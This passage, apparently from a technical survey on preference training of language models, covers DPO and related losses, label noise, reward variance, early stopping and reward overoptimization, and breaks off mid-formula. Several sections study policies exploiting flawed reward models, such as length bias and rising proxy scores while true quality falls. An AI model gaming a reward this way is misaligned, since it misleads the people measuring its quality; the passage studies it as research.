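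Most developers will not have noticed the dead zone, because they train with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimizers divide each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. β scales both the gradient and this estimate, so it would cancel exactly if Adam didn't add a tiny constant (10⁻⁸ by default) to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The constant matters only when the gradients are also tiny. For Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov estimates that it halved the first updates at β ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. In AdamW runs on the same dataset, the policy learned clearly at β = 0.001 and stayed near the reference at 10⁻⁶ and below. So the usual expectation, that a lower β lets the policy move further and therefore exposes it to more noise, is roughly right for Adam at ordinary settings.

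### Which pairs push hardest

The choice of pairs also affects speed. In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove an upper bound on the smallest DPO gradient reached within a given number of steps. A lower β reduces this bound, and so does a larger share of pairs with both a clear true preference and a large margin under the current policy. They conclude that both changes speed up convergence.

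A small gradient, however, is weak evidence of progress. In Kruzhilov's runs with β = 0.0005, the gradients were tiny from the first step, and the policy hardly moved. Pairs with large margins in the right direction also have small gradients, because the policy has already learned them. The theorem about choosing data also contains a slip. As printed, it gives the recommended pairs less weight than uniform sampling would, which makes the bound worse. The conclusion requires giving them more weight than uniform sampling would.

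Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, started from two often conflicting recommendations. Some earlier work favoured pairs with a large gap in a reward model's scores, while other work favoured pairs with a small implicit margin, which is the reward gap implied by the policy's own probabilities (for DPO, z = βΔ). Both follow from the idea that a pair is useful if the policy still has far to go on it. The obvious score is then the reward model's gap minus the implicit margin.

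That score selects mistakes. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy favored the correct one by 5.5. The difference is 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the pair looks very valuable. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the absolute values, |6.2| − |−5.5| = 0.7, which is below average. GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often in the top 10% of pairs by their score than in the top 10% by the earlier one. For both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training on the top 40% by their score also gave better results than either older rule.

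DPO has the same weakness even without any selection. At z = −5.5 the factor σ(−z) is 0.996, about twice its value of 0.5 for a pair on which the policy is neutral. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the policy most firmly contradicts the label, which include both real mistakes by the policy and labelling errors. Favouring these pairs speeds up training but increases exposure to wrong labels. Filtering them out by absolute value also removes pairs where the label is right and the policy is confidently wrong.

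### Changing β to suit the data

An earlier paper, *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), proposed varying β during training. Wu and colleagues trained small Pythia models on two versions of HH-RLHF. The "low gap" version used the original pairs. In the "high gap" version, a fine-tuned Pythia model wrote the rejected responses, which made them easier to distinguish from the preferred ones. On low-gap pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On high-gap pairs, a higher β tended to help, which Wu and colleagues attribute to overfitting at low β.

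Their method therefore sets β for each batch of pairs:

β = β₀ [1 + α(M − M₀)].

Here M is the batch's average scaled margin, M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and α controls the strength of the adjustment. The method also trains on only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with margins close to the average. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 51.5% with ordinary DPO to 57.1% with the full method. Filtering alone, with β fixed, gave 53.4%.

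On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, giving each pair its own β won only 17% of comparisons, compared with 29% for ordinary DPO and 35% for batch-level β. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers, and the double role of β may be one reason. They raised β to make updates more cautious, but raising β strengthens the push, β σ(−βΔ), until z = βΔ reaches about 1.28, and weakens it only above that.

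In another test, they found that dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients in each batch worked better than dropping those with the smallest gradients, or some of each. They suspect that many of the dropped pairs had reversed labels. So in these experiments, the pairs that contributed most to speed were the best ones to drop. The models and the GPT-4 judge are old, though, and nobody checked the suspected labels by hand.

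### Momentum

Momentum is a standard way to speed up optimization: after each update, continue some way in the same direction. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply it to DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the pairs with the current policy as the reference. Momentum then extrapolates from the last two trained policies:

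log π_next = log π_new + α(log π_new − log π_old), up to normalization.

A proven bound on the shortfall in reward has two parts. The first comes from stopping after finitely many rounds, and momentum multiplies it by 1 − α. The second is sampling error, which momentum multiplies by 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.3, the first part shrinks by 30% and the second grows by 43%. Cancelling that growth would take about twice as many labels per round.

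With momentum, the reward learned in each round is eventually multiplied by 1/(1 − α) in the policy's log-probabilities. This has the same effect as dividing β by that factor, and it amplifies errors in the reward as much as the accurate part. Momentum saves rounds, but when data is finite, it also increases exposure to noise.

He et al. tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. After three rounds, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.7% with momentum and 30.0% without. Two rounds with momentum gave about the same uncorrected win rate as three without, so momentum saved a round. But the reward model gave long answers higher scores, and momentum increased the effect of that bias. The average answer grew from 1,676 characters before training to 2,736 with ordinary DPO and 2,950 with momentum.

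These experiments don't test the predicted tradeoff, because He and colleagues did not vary the number of labels. Win rates also did not change smoothly with α. After the first round, the win rate was 25.4% without extrapolation, 28.2% at α = 0.3, and 24.4% at α = 0.4. Variation this large makes a gain of 1.7 points hard to interpret.

### Reward variance and accurate but slow reward models

When reinforcement learning replaces DPO, speed depends on how the reward model scores the responses that the policy actually gives. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, or logit, for each response. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of response y is

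π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

If the likely responses all have nearly the same reward, these terms are all small. In the earlier example with three responses, the correct answer starts with a probability of 38% and has a true reward of 1, while the other two have 0, so the push on it is 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.24. A reward model that gives the correct answer 0.01 instead of 1 ranks the answers in the same order, but the push is a hundred times weaker.

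Multiplying the rewards by 100 would fix this example, but it would not help a reward model that already uses its full range and whose large reward gaps are between responses the policy almost never gives.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relates optimization speed to reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. It proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. High accuracy, meaning a large share of pairs ranked correctly, doesn't prevent slow optimization, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which improvement is arbitrarily slow, and an almost completely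 inaccurate one under which it is fast because one good response gets a much higher reward than the rest. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

The main experiment used a strong reward model as the gold reward and five weaker ones trained on its labels. It also used a reward model that was perfectly accurate but slow to optimize, made by shrinking the gaps between gold rewards without changing their order. The experiment put all the rewards on the same scale, then used each one, including the gold reward, to train a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

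| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback's responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% |
| Gold reward with shrunken gaps | 0.11 | 100% |

The gold reward rose much more slowly under the accurate reward model whose reward gaps had been shrunk than under less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models improved the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. After one epoch, improvement in the gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Both correlations come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative one is weak evidence that accuracy slows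 improvement.

The early lead did not last, because with longer training on a weaker reward model the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. More accurate models also typically reached a given gold reward at a lower KL. High variance therefore speeds up movement toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise to match.

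## What wrong labels do during training

Early in training, a model mostly learns patterns that many preference pairs share, and scattered wrong labels largely cancel out. Later, it begins to fit individual labels, including the wrong ones. The harm from wrong labels therefore depends on how long training runs and on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern that the model can learn.

### Lucky wins and unlimited margins

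Suppose annotators compare each of two responses with the same standard answer. Response A wins 600 of its 1,000 comparisons, and response B wins its only comparison. Under the logistic loss, the best-fitting reward gap between A and the standard answer is 0.41, as it would be for any 60/40 split. For B, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so there is no best-fitting gap, whether B won on merit, by chance or through a misclick.

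A's reward is higher at first. Suppose all rewards start at 0 and the standard answer's reward stays there. The push on A's reward is then 600 − 1,000σ(r_A) and the push on B's is 1 − σ(r_B), so the first step moves A's reward 200 times as far as B's. If A's reward gets within 1% of its final value after 100 small steps, B's reward passes it at around step 4,500, reaches 2.1 by step 45,000 and 4.5 by step 450,000, and never stops rising.

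Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, traced this problem to the quantity that RLHF maximizes. They wrote a more general objective:

maximize E[Ψ(P(y beats y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the policy and y′ from a fixed distribution of comparison responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% then adds 0.41 to Ψ, raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, and reaching 100% makes Ψ infinite. The KL penalty is finite (never giving a response that the reference policy gives 10% of the time costs only about 0.11), so no β stops the policy from dropping a response that lost its only comparison.

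This is normal, because preference datasets commonly hold just two responses per prompt, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out. When each pair has only one label, every recorded preference looks unanimous.

IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which can't exceed 1. It also doesn't require the Bradley–Terry assumption, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). But IPO only limits the size of the mistake and doesn't remove it. If a response wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the squared loss is lowest at a margin of Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, A's record gives a margin of 1 and B's single win gives a margin of 5, so B still ranks first.

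In a language model, all pairs share the same weights, so raising B's reward also affects other responses. Margins grow without limit only if the model can fit every label at once. Large models come close to fitting every label after enough passes over a small dataset.

### Reward overfitting and iterative data smoothing

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) attribute two problems in RLHF to rare comparisons: reward models get worse on test data after about one epoch, and policies trained on them eventually decline in true quality. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. Even with honest raters, the third response has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, a fully trained reward model ranks it first.

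A larger dataset doesn't help if it keeps adding responses that are just as rare. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a case where the third response gets one comparison on average, however large n is. For any n above 500, there is at least a 9% chance that the test loss becomes arbitrarily large and that maximizing the learned reward leads to a response worth 0. With many rare responses, at least one will almost certainly cause such a loss.

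Their remedy, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels as well as the model:

1. Give each comparison a label y, which starts at 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Move each label part of the way to the model's own prediction: y ← (1 − b)y + b · (predicted probability that the first response wins).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

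If a response has many comparisons, its reward changes much faster than the labels and fits the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. With only one comparison, the model still predicts about 50% while the label is changing, so the label drifts toward 0.5 and stops changing the reward.

For a single pair and small steps, the gap g settles where

σ(g) = w − (b/s)g.

Here w is the share of comparisons won, and s, the speed at which training moves the gap, is proportional to the number of comparisons. If b/s is 10 for response B, its gap stops at 0.05. For A, which has 1,000 times as many comparisons, b/s is 0.01 and the gap stops at 0.39. A then stays ahead however long training runs. In Zhu and colleagues' own equations, the gap can come to rest only at zero, so even A's lead would eventually disappear. But those equations treat the labels of lost comparisons as mirror images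 of the labels of won ones, and the algorithm does not.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF prompts and responses. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and supplied new labels, drawn at random from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. Ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss with smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. They then trained a small policy with PPO, using the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the smoothed one.

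Smoothing protects against conclusions that rest on very few labels, but it can't identify which labels are wrong. If a fifth of A's 1,000 labels are reversed, the method learns the distorted win rate.

### Why mislabelled pairs gain weight

In DPO, every pair's weight, σ(−z), starts at 0.5, so if 20% of labels are wrong, they initially supply 20% of the total weight in the gradient. The correct labels outweigh them, and the model learns the pattern that the correct labels share.

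The wrong labels gain influence as the model learns. Once the model favours the truly better response by a scaled margin of 1 on every pair, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.27 and a mislabelled one 0.73, so the wrong labels contribute 40% of the total weight. At a margin of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, they contribute half, and the gradients from correct and wrong labels cancel on anything that all the pairs have in common. The model can then lower the loss further only by memorizing the mislabelled pairs, using details that single out individual pairs, such as an unusual phrase in one prompt. As it does so, the margins on the mislabelled pairs turn positive and their weights fall too, but by then the model has already learned the wrong labels.

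Liang and colleagues criticize DPO for this weighting, and some of their measurements fit the account. They flipped labels in the Reddit summarization data, trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and sorted the pairs by loss. Only about 34% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels. The losses on flipped and unflipped pairs were also closer together in the second epoch than in the first. The second epoch's losses were measured relative to the model after the first, so they reflect what the second pass added. That pass apparently pushed the model toward right and wrong labels to a similar degree, as memorization would. However, the losses would also be similar if the second pass had changed little.

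### How much noise a briefly trained model tolerates

Im and Li prove that training can tolerate a flip rate close to 50% if it stops early and the data are clear enough. Their theorem covers a simplified task in which the model reads a statement and answers with one of two tokens, such as "yes" or "no". The network turns each statement into an embedding, a vector of d numbers scaled to length 1. Training changes only the last layer, which converts the embedding into token probabilities.

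Half of the n examples have one correct answer and half have the other. The embeddings of each half cluster around a direction of their own, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a normal distribution on the surface of a sphere. Two properties of these clusters matter:

- Separation is the angle 2φ between the two directions.
- Concentration, γ, is how tightly the embeddings cluster. At γ = 2, an embedding has an average cosine similarity of about 0.62 with its cluster's direction. At γ = 1/8, the average is only 0.06.

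Each label is then flipped with probability ε. The theorem allows training up to time

t ≤ sin(δ) · τ / (4β²D),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate, D measures the curvature of the loss (1/4 for DPO) and δ limits how far the boundary between the two answers may turn during training. The tolerated noise is

ε ≤ ½ − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n / n),

with C = 16/(γ/(5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ)² + 3/2. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 4/n − 8/(n²d²), the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most a constant times

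exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))).

For γ = 1 and d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent is −273, so the error is practically zero. The theorem also requires that n ≥ 25, d ≥ 64, tan φ ≤ √(log n) and the difference inside the brackets in C be positive.

The first training step explains why so much noise is tolerable. It moves the boundary according to the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. On average, random flips multiply this difference by 1 − 2ε and leave its direction unchanged. Using a finite sample adds a random error that changes the direction, but this error shrinks as n grows. The boundary stays nearly right as long as the reduced difference is much larger than the error, and the time limit keeps later steps from turning the boundary far from its first position. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which includes the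 same noise factor as simple vote counting.

A second part of the theorem covers flip rates near ε = ½, where accuracy approaches 50% in nearly a straight line. Reversing every label would reverse every prediction, so the expected errors at flip rates ε and 1 − ε add up to 1. The expected error is therefore exactly 50% at ε = ½, and its curve has no bend there.

Taken literally, the guarantee doesn't apply to any real dataset. The difference in C can be positive only if the clusters point at least 157° apart, but the distances and vector lengths that Im and Li report for Llama-3.1-8B imply angles of only about 2° and 8° in their two main test datasets. Even with clusters that far apart, the condition on tan φ requires more than 26 billion examples. δ must also be below 0.01, so DPO training has to stop before any scaled margin exceeds about 0.02. The theorem suggests what shape to expect,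 but only experiments can show whether that shape appears in practice.

In the synthetic experiments, Im and Li drew embeddings with d = 512 from the assumed distribution and trained a linear model for 10 epochs with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They varied γ from 1/8 to 2 and the number of examples from 200 to 2,000, with 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed high over a wide range of flip rates when the data were concentrated or there were more examples, but it fell at much lower flip rates when the data were diffuse. All three losses gave the same pattern.

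They then fine-tuned all the weights of Llama models for two epochs on datasets from Anthropic, which test whether a model expresses a given attitude. One covers a desire to remove safety precautions. The other covers willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. Im and Li measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of the two groups:

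| Model | Safety precautions | Acausal trades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Accuracy fell only at a higher flip rate on the acausal-trade data, which was better separated. On both datasets, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust and the 3-billion-parameter model the least, matching how well each model separated the data. Three models are too few to prove that separation is the cause, since they also differ in size and training. Still, the results suggest measuring separation as a quick check before preference training, using the model to be trained, because a dataset that is well separated for one model may not be for another.

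### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

In an early controlled test, Gao, Alon and Metzler used a 770-million-parameter T5 model as the policy and an 11-billion-parameter one as the gold reward model. They sampled eight responses per prompt from the policy, grouped them into four pairs, labelled the pairs by gold reward and added noise to the labels. After DPO training, they measured how often the trained policy's response had a higher gold reward than the starting model's.

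Below 30% noise, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where labels carry no information, it made the policy worse than the starting model. Random flips, Bradley–Terry-style noise and errors in a reward model did about equal harm at the same noise rate. Raising β generally didn't help and sometimes hurt. More dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training) clearly hurt.

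Later papers often cite the largest reported effect without saying when it occurs. For instance, Liang and colleagues write that 10% more noise may lower DPO's win rate by 30%, but don't mention that this happens only above 40% noise.

Their own experiments show how much the harm from wrong labels varies. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random in several datasets and trained 7-billion-parameter models on them. GPT-4 then compared the UltraFeedback models' outputs with those of text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and the summarization models' outputs with the preferred summaries in the dataset.

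In the most recent of these experiments, the flips depend on the content. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, scored pairs with a rule based on features such as response length, then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model for one epoch and reported its accuracy in ranking clean test pairs and its win rate against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. One of their datasets was HH Golden, a variant of HH-RLHF in which preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart.

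| DPO experiment | Measure | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues: Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | win rate | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| Liang and colleagues: Mistral-7B, summaries | win rate | 63% | 57% | 50% |
| Liang and colleagues: Llama-2-7B, summaries | win rate | 57% | 42% | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues: Pythia-1B, HH Golden | accuracy | 99% | 84% | 59% |
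| Xu and colleagues: Pythia-1B, HH Golden | win rate | 87% | 30% | 27% |
| Xu and colleagues: Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | accuracy | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| Xu and colleagues: Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | win rate | 67% | 56% | 64% |

The accuracies on HH Golden suggest that the model learned the flipping rule. A model that learned it perfectly would rank 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of clean pairs correctly as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 40%. The measured accuracies were 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. Errors that depend on length look like a real preference about length, so the model fits them. It could have averaged out random flips on such clear data.

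### Why some studies find a steep fall and others almost none

A 30-point fall in win rate and a nearly flat accuracy curve are compatible, partly because they can describe different parts of the same curve. Suppose clean labels put the correct answer ahead by k standard errors. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels shrinks that lead to (1 − 2ε)k. If the random error is normally distributed, the chance of learning the correct answer is as follows.

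| Flip rate ε | k = 4 | k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 79% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 73% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 79% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

With k = 4, the first 10 percentage points of noise barely reduce accuracy, while the last 10 reduce it by 29 points. With k = 1, accuracy declines steadily. Better-separated data raise k, as do more comparisons. Quadrupling the number of comparisons doubles k. This pattern matches what Im and Li observed, and it explains why Gao, Alon and Metzler found the steepest declines only above 40% noise.

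The measures also differ. Accuracy depends only on whether the model puts the better response of a test pair first, so shrinking a margin from 5 to 1 changes nothing. A win rate depends on the text that the model writes, which can get worse even if it still ranks the test pairs correctly. On HH Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy from 99% to 93.5% but the win rate from 87% to 34%. On UltraFeedback the opposite happened at 40% flips: accuracy was close to chance, yet the model still won 64% of comparisons with its starting point. (The run without flips also had more training pairs on that dataset, so its numbers aren't strictly comparable with the rest.)

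Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse on HH Golden to overfitting, which they think is worse when the preferred and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions. They did not test this separately, but it is plausible, because flipping the labels on such a pair teaches the model to write in the style of the rejected responses.

How far win rates fall also depends on the opponent. Win rates against text-davinci-003 start at 91%, so a model can get noticeably worse and still beat it most of the time. The summarization models are compared with human-preferred summaries, which are harder to beat, so a similar loss of quality lowers their win rates more. None of these experiments shows how much a given amount of noise reduces quality in general.

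### What early stopping can and cannot do

Early stopping works because the first gradient steps favor responses with more net wins (wins minus losses). Zhu and colleagues prove that if all rewards start equal, the difference between two responses' rewards after one step is proportional to the difference in their net wins. A response with only one comparison can have at most one net win, so a lucky win can't put it ahead of a response with hundreds.

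In Liang and colleagues' summarization experiments, the best time to stop training depended on the amount of label noise. Without added label flips, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49% after one epoch of DPO to 54% after two. With 20% of labels flipped, it was 42% after one epoch and 39% after three, and Mistral-7B's fell from 57% to 49% over the same period. Quality can also peak within the first epoch, so stopping at the end of it may be too late.

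After one training step, a response's reward depends on its net wins, which favours responses that appear often. A response with 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, while one with 90 wins in 100 has only 80. The first therefore gets the higher reward, although the win rates imply reward gaps of 0.41 for the first and 2.2 for the second. More training corrects this mistake, but it also raises the rewards of responses that won by luck.

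Stopping early does little against labeling errors that follow a pattern, because the model learns common patterns first. Xu and colleagues trained for only one epoch, and label flips that depended on the content still did severe damage. Stopping early also doesn't make it safe to optimize a policy against the reward model for long. In Zhu and colleagues' PPO experiment, the ordinary reward model was already the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and the gold reward still fell.

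Developers also need to know when to stop training. If validation labels are flipped at random at a constant rate ε, the best checkpoint still scores highest on average, but the differences between checkpoints shrink by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.25, a real improvement of 2 points measures as only 1 point. Patterned errors are more dangerous because the validation labels usually contain them too. If a rule flips 20% of both training and validation labels, a model that has learned the rule scores 100% on validation, while a model with the correct preferences scores 80%. A small set of carefully checked labels would expose this problem, and comparing the model's outputs would catch declines that ranking accuracy misses.

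## How quality rises and falls as optimization continues

To find the point where more optimization starts to reduce quality, researchers need a measure of quality that training does not optimize. Most of the measurements use a gold reward or a judge model instead of human raters, because tracing the curve would take ratings at many points in training, and detecting small differences would take many ratings at each point.

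### The first curves, from 2022

In the gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model had 6 billion parameters and the reward models trained on its labels had 3 million to 3 billion. The team optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these, using best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. With distance measured as d = √KL, the average gain in gold reward followed two simple formulas:

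- best-of-N: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Under the best-of-N formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. Overshooting the peak by a given factor therefore undoes less of the improvement in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

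The best-of-N formula still fit when tested beyond the range of data used to choose it. The team chose it after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and only then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 (a KL of about 10).

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts look nothing like them. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter reward model doing the selecting, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 30 was about stirring liquids, the best of 100 was a tornado, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole. The learned score for these four answers rose from 0.23 to 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95, while the gold score went from 0.48 to −0.15, −0.34 and 0.55. (The gold model apparently liked the pothole better than the sponge, a reminder that a gold reward is only a stand-in for quality.)

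Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models lowered b but hardly changed a, so they delayed the decline without making early progress faster for a given KL. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. A higher β made a run settle at a lower KL but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

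More comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less decline, but the team found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons, n. Developers therefore still could not tell from the size of a dataset how far a policy could safely move. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. The validation loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Larger reward models did not need much less data than smaller ones to pass this threshold, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. The team also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whether the loss came from more parameters or more data.

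### Imperfect rewards that give other curves

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall when the reward model is flawed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. This reward gets every value wrong but still ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-N never makes the output worse on average. Citing earlier work by Khalaf and others, the paper lists four ways quality can change under best-of-N and similar methods: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

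True reward can also fall before it rises. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 90% of the time, a bad answer that the reward model overrates 9% of the time, and an excellent answer that gets the highest learned reward 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1. If the reward model selects the best of N answers, the average true reward is 0.46 at N = 1. It falls to 0.24 at N = 17, because the selected answer is usually the overrated one, then climbs to 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. A developer who tested only small values of N would conclude that this reward model was useless.

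How quality changes with further optimization depends on which responses the reward model overrates and how common those responses are. Measured curves are therefore specific to the models and datasets used. Experiments have repeatedly found that quality rises and then falls, but no theorem guarantees this pattern.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC can peak within the first epoch

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that DPO would overoptimize in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

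Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, for all three losses. In loosely constrained runs, where β was low, most models did best after about a quarter of the epoch (23,000 pairs, or about 180 training steps) and then got worse while KL kept growing. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 steps, so quality peaked soon after it reached its maximum. With 256 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 3 percentage points, so individual points on these curves are imprecise. The overall rise and fall is more credible than any single point because it recurs across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC also produced this pattern with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on HH-RLHF.

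The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy for a given β, and its quality began to decline almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline in quality. This fits the argument that a finite margin target limits how far training can go.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL fit them about as well. The data support a rise and fall on a √KL scale but don't determine the exact formula.

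The metrics that developers normally watch during training were poor guides to win rate. For DPO and SLiC, preference accuracy (the share of preference pairs that the model ranked correctly) had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no more informative. Picking the checkpoint with the best preference accuracy may therefore improve text quality little more than picking one at random.

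Length is one possible cause of the decline, since people often prefer longer summaries and a model can learn to write long ones instead of good ones. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of DPO's implicit reward a response's length could explain. Length explained more of the reward for the smallest model than for the other two, and more in runs that stayed closer to the reference policy. A length penalty changed the relationship between KL and win rate but did not remove the decline, so length can't be the whole explanation.

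A more general proposed explanation is that the DPO loss depends only on how the two responses in each pair compare, so it does not directly constrain responses outside the data. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equally often, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The loss is lowest when the policy gives A and B equal probability. This is true of a policy that gives them 50% each, but also of one that gives them 1% each and gives C, which is in no comparison, the other 98%. In a toy experiment with a small recurrent network and a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the training data, and these sequences differed between repeated DPO runs.

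During training, the log-probability of the preferred responses usually falls along with that of the rejected ones, and some of this fall seems necessary. In these experiments, the win rate at first improved as the log-probability of the preferred responses fell, and dropped only after it had fallen past a certain point.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) later found the same early peak when training Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs. At β = 0.01, DPO and several variants peaked after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as KL grew. The same gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so a mismatch between the annotators' preferences and the judge's can't explain the decline.

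In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) describe overoptimization as a well-known weakness of DPO that can even leave a model worse than it was before preference training. Their ensemble method outperformed DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. They also warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop, because it is only a loose proxy for output quality. Quality peaked at about a quarter of an epoch with the Pythia models and somewhat later with Llama-3.2-3B, and it hardly declined at all with the largest IPO model, so stopping at 25% of an epoch is not a reliable general rule.

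### How much improvement n comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question that the 2022 experiments left open. Their answer is that the attainable gain in true reward grows like

√min(log n, K),

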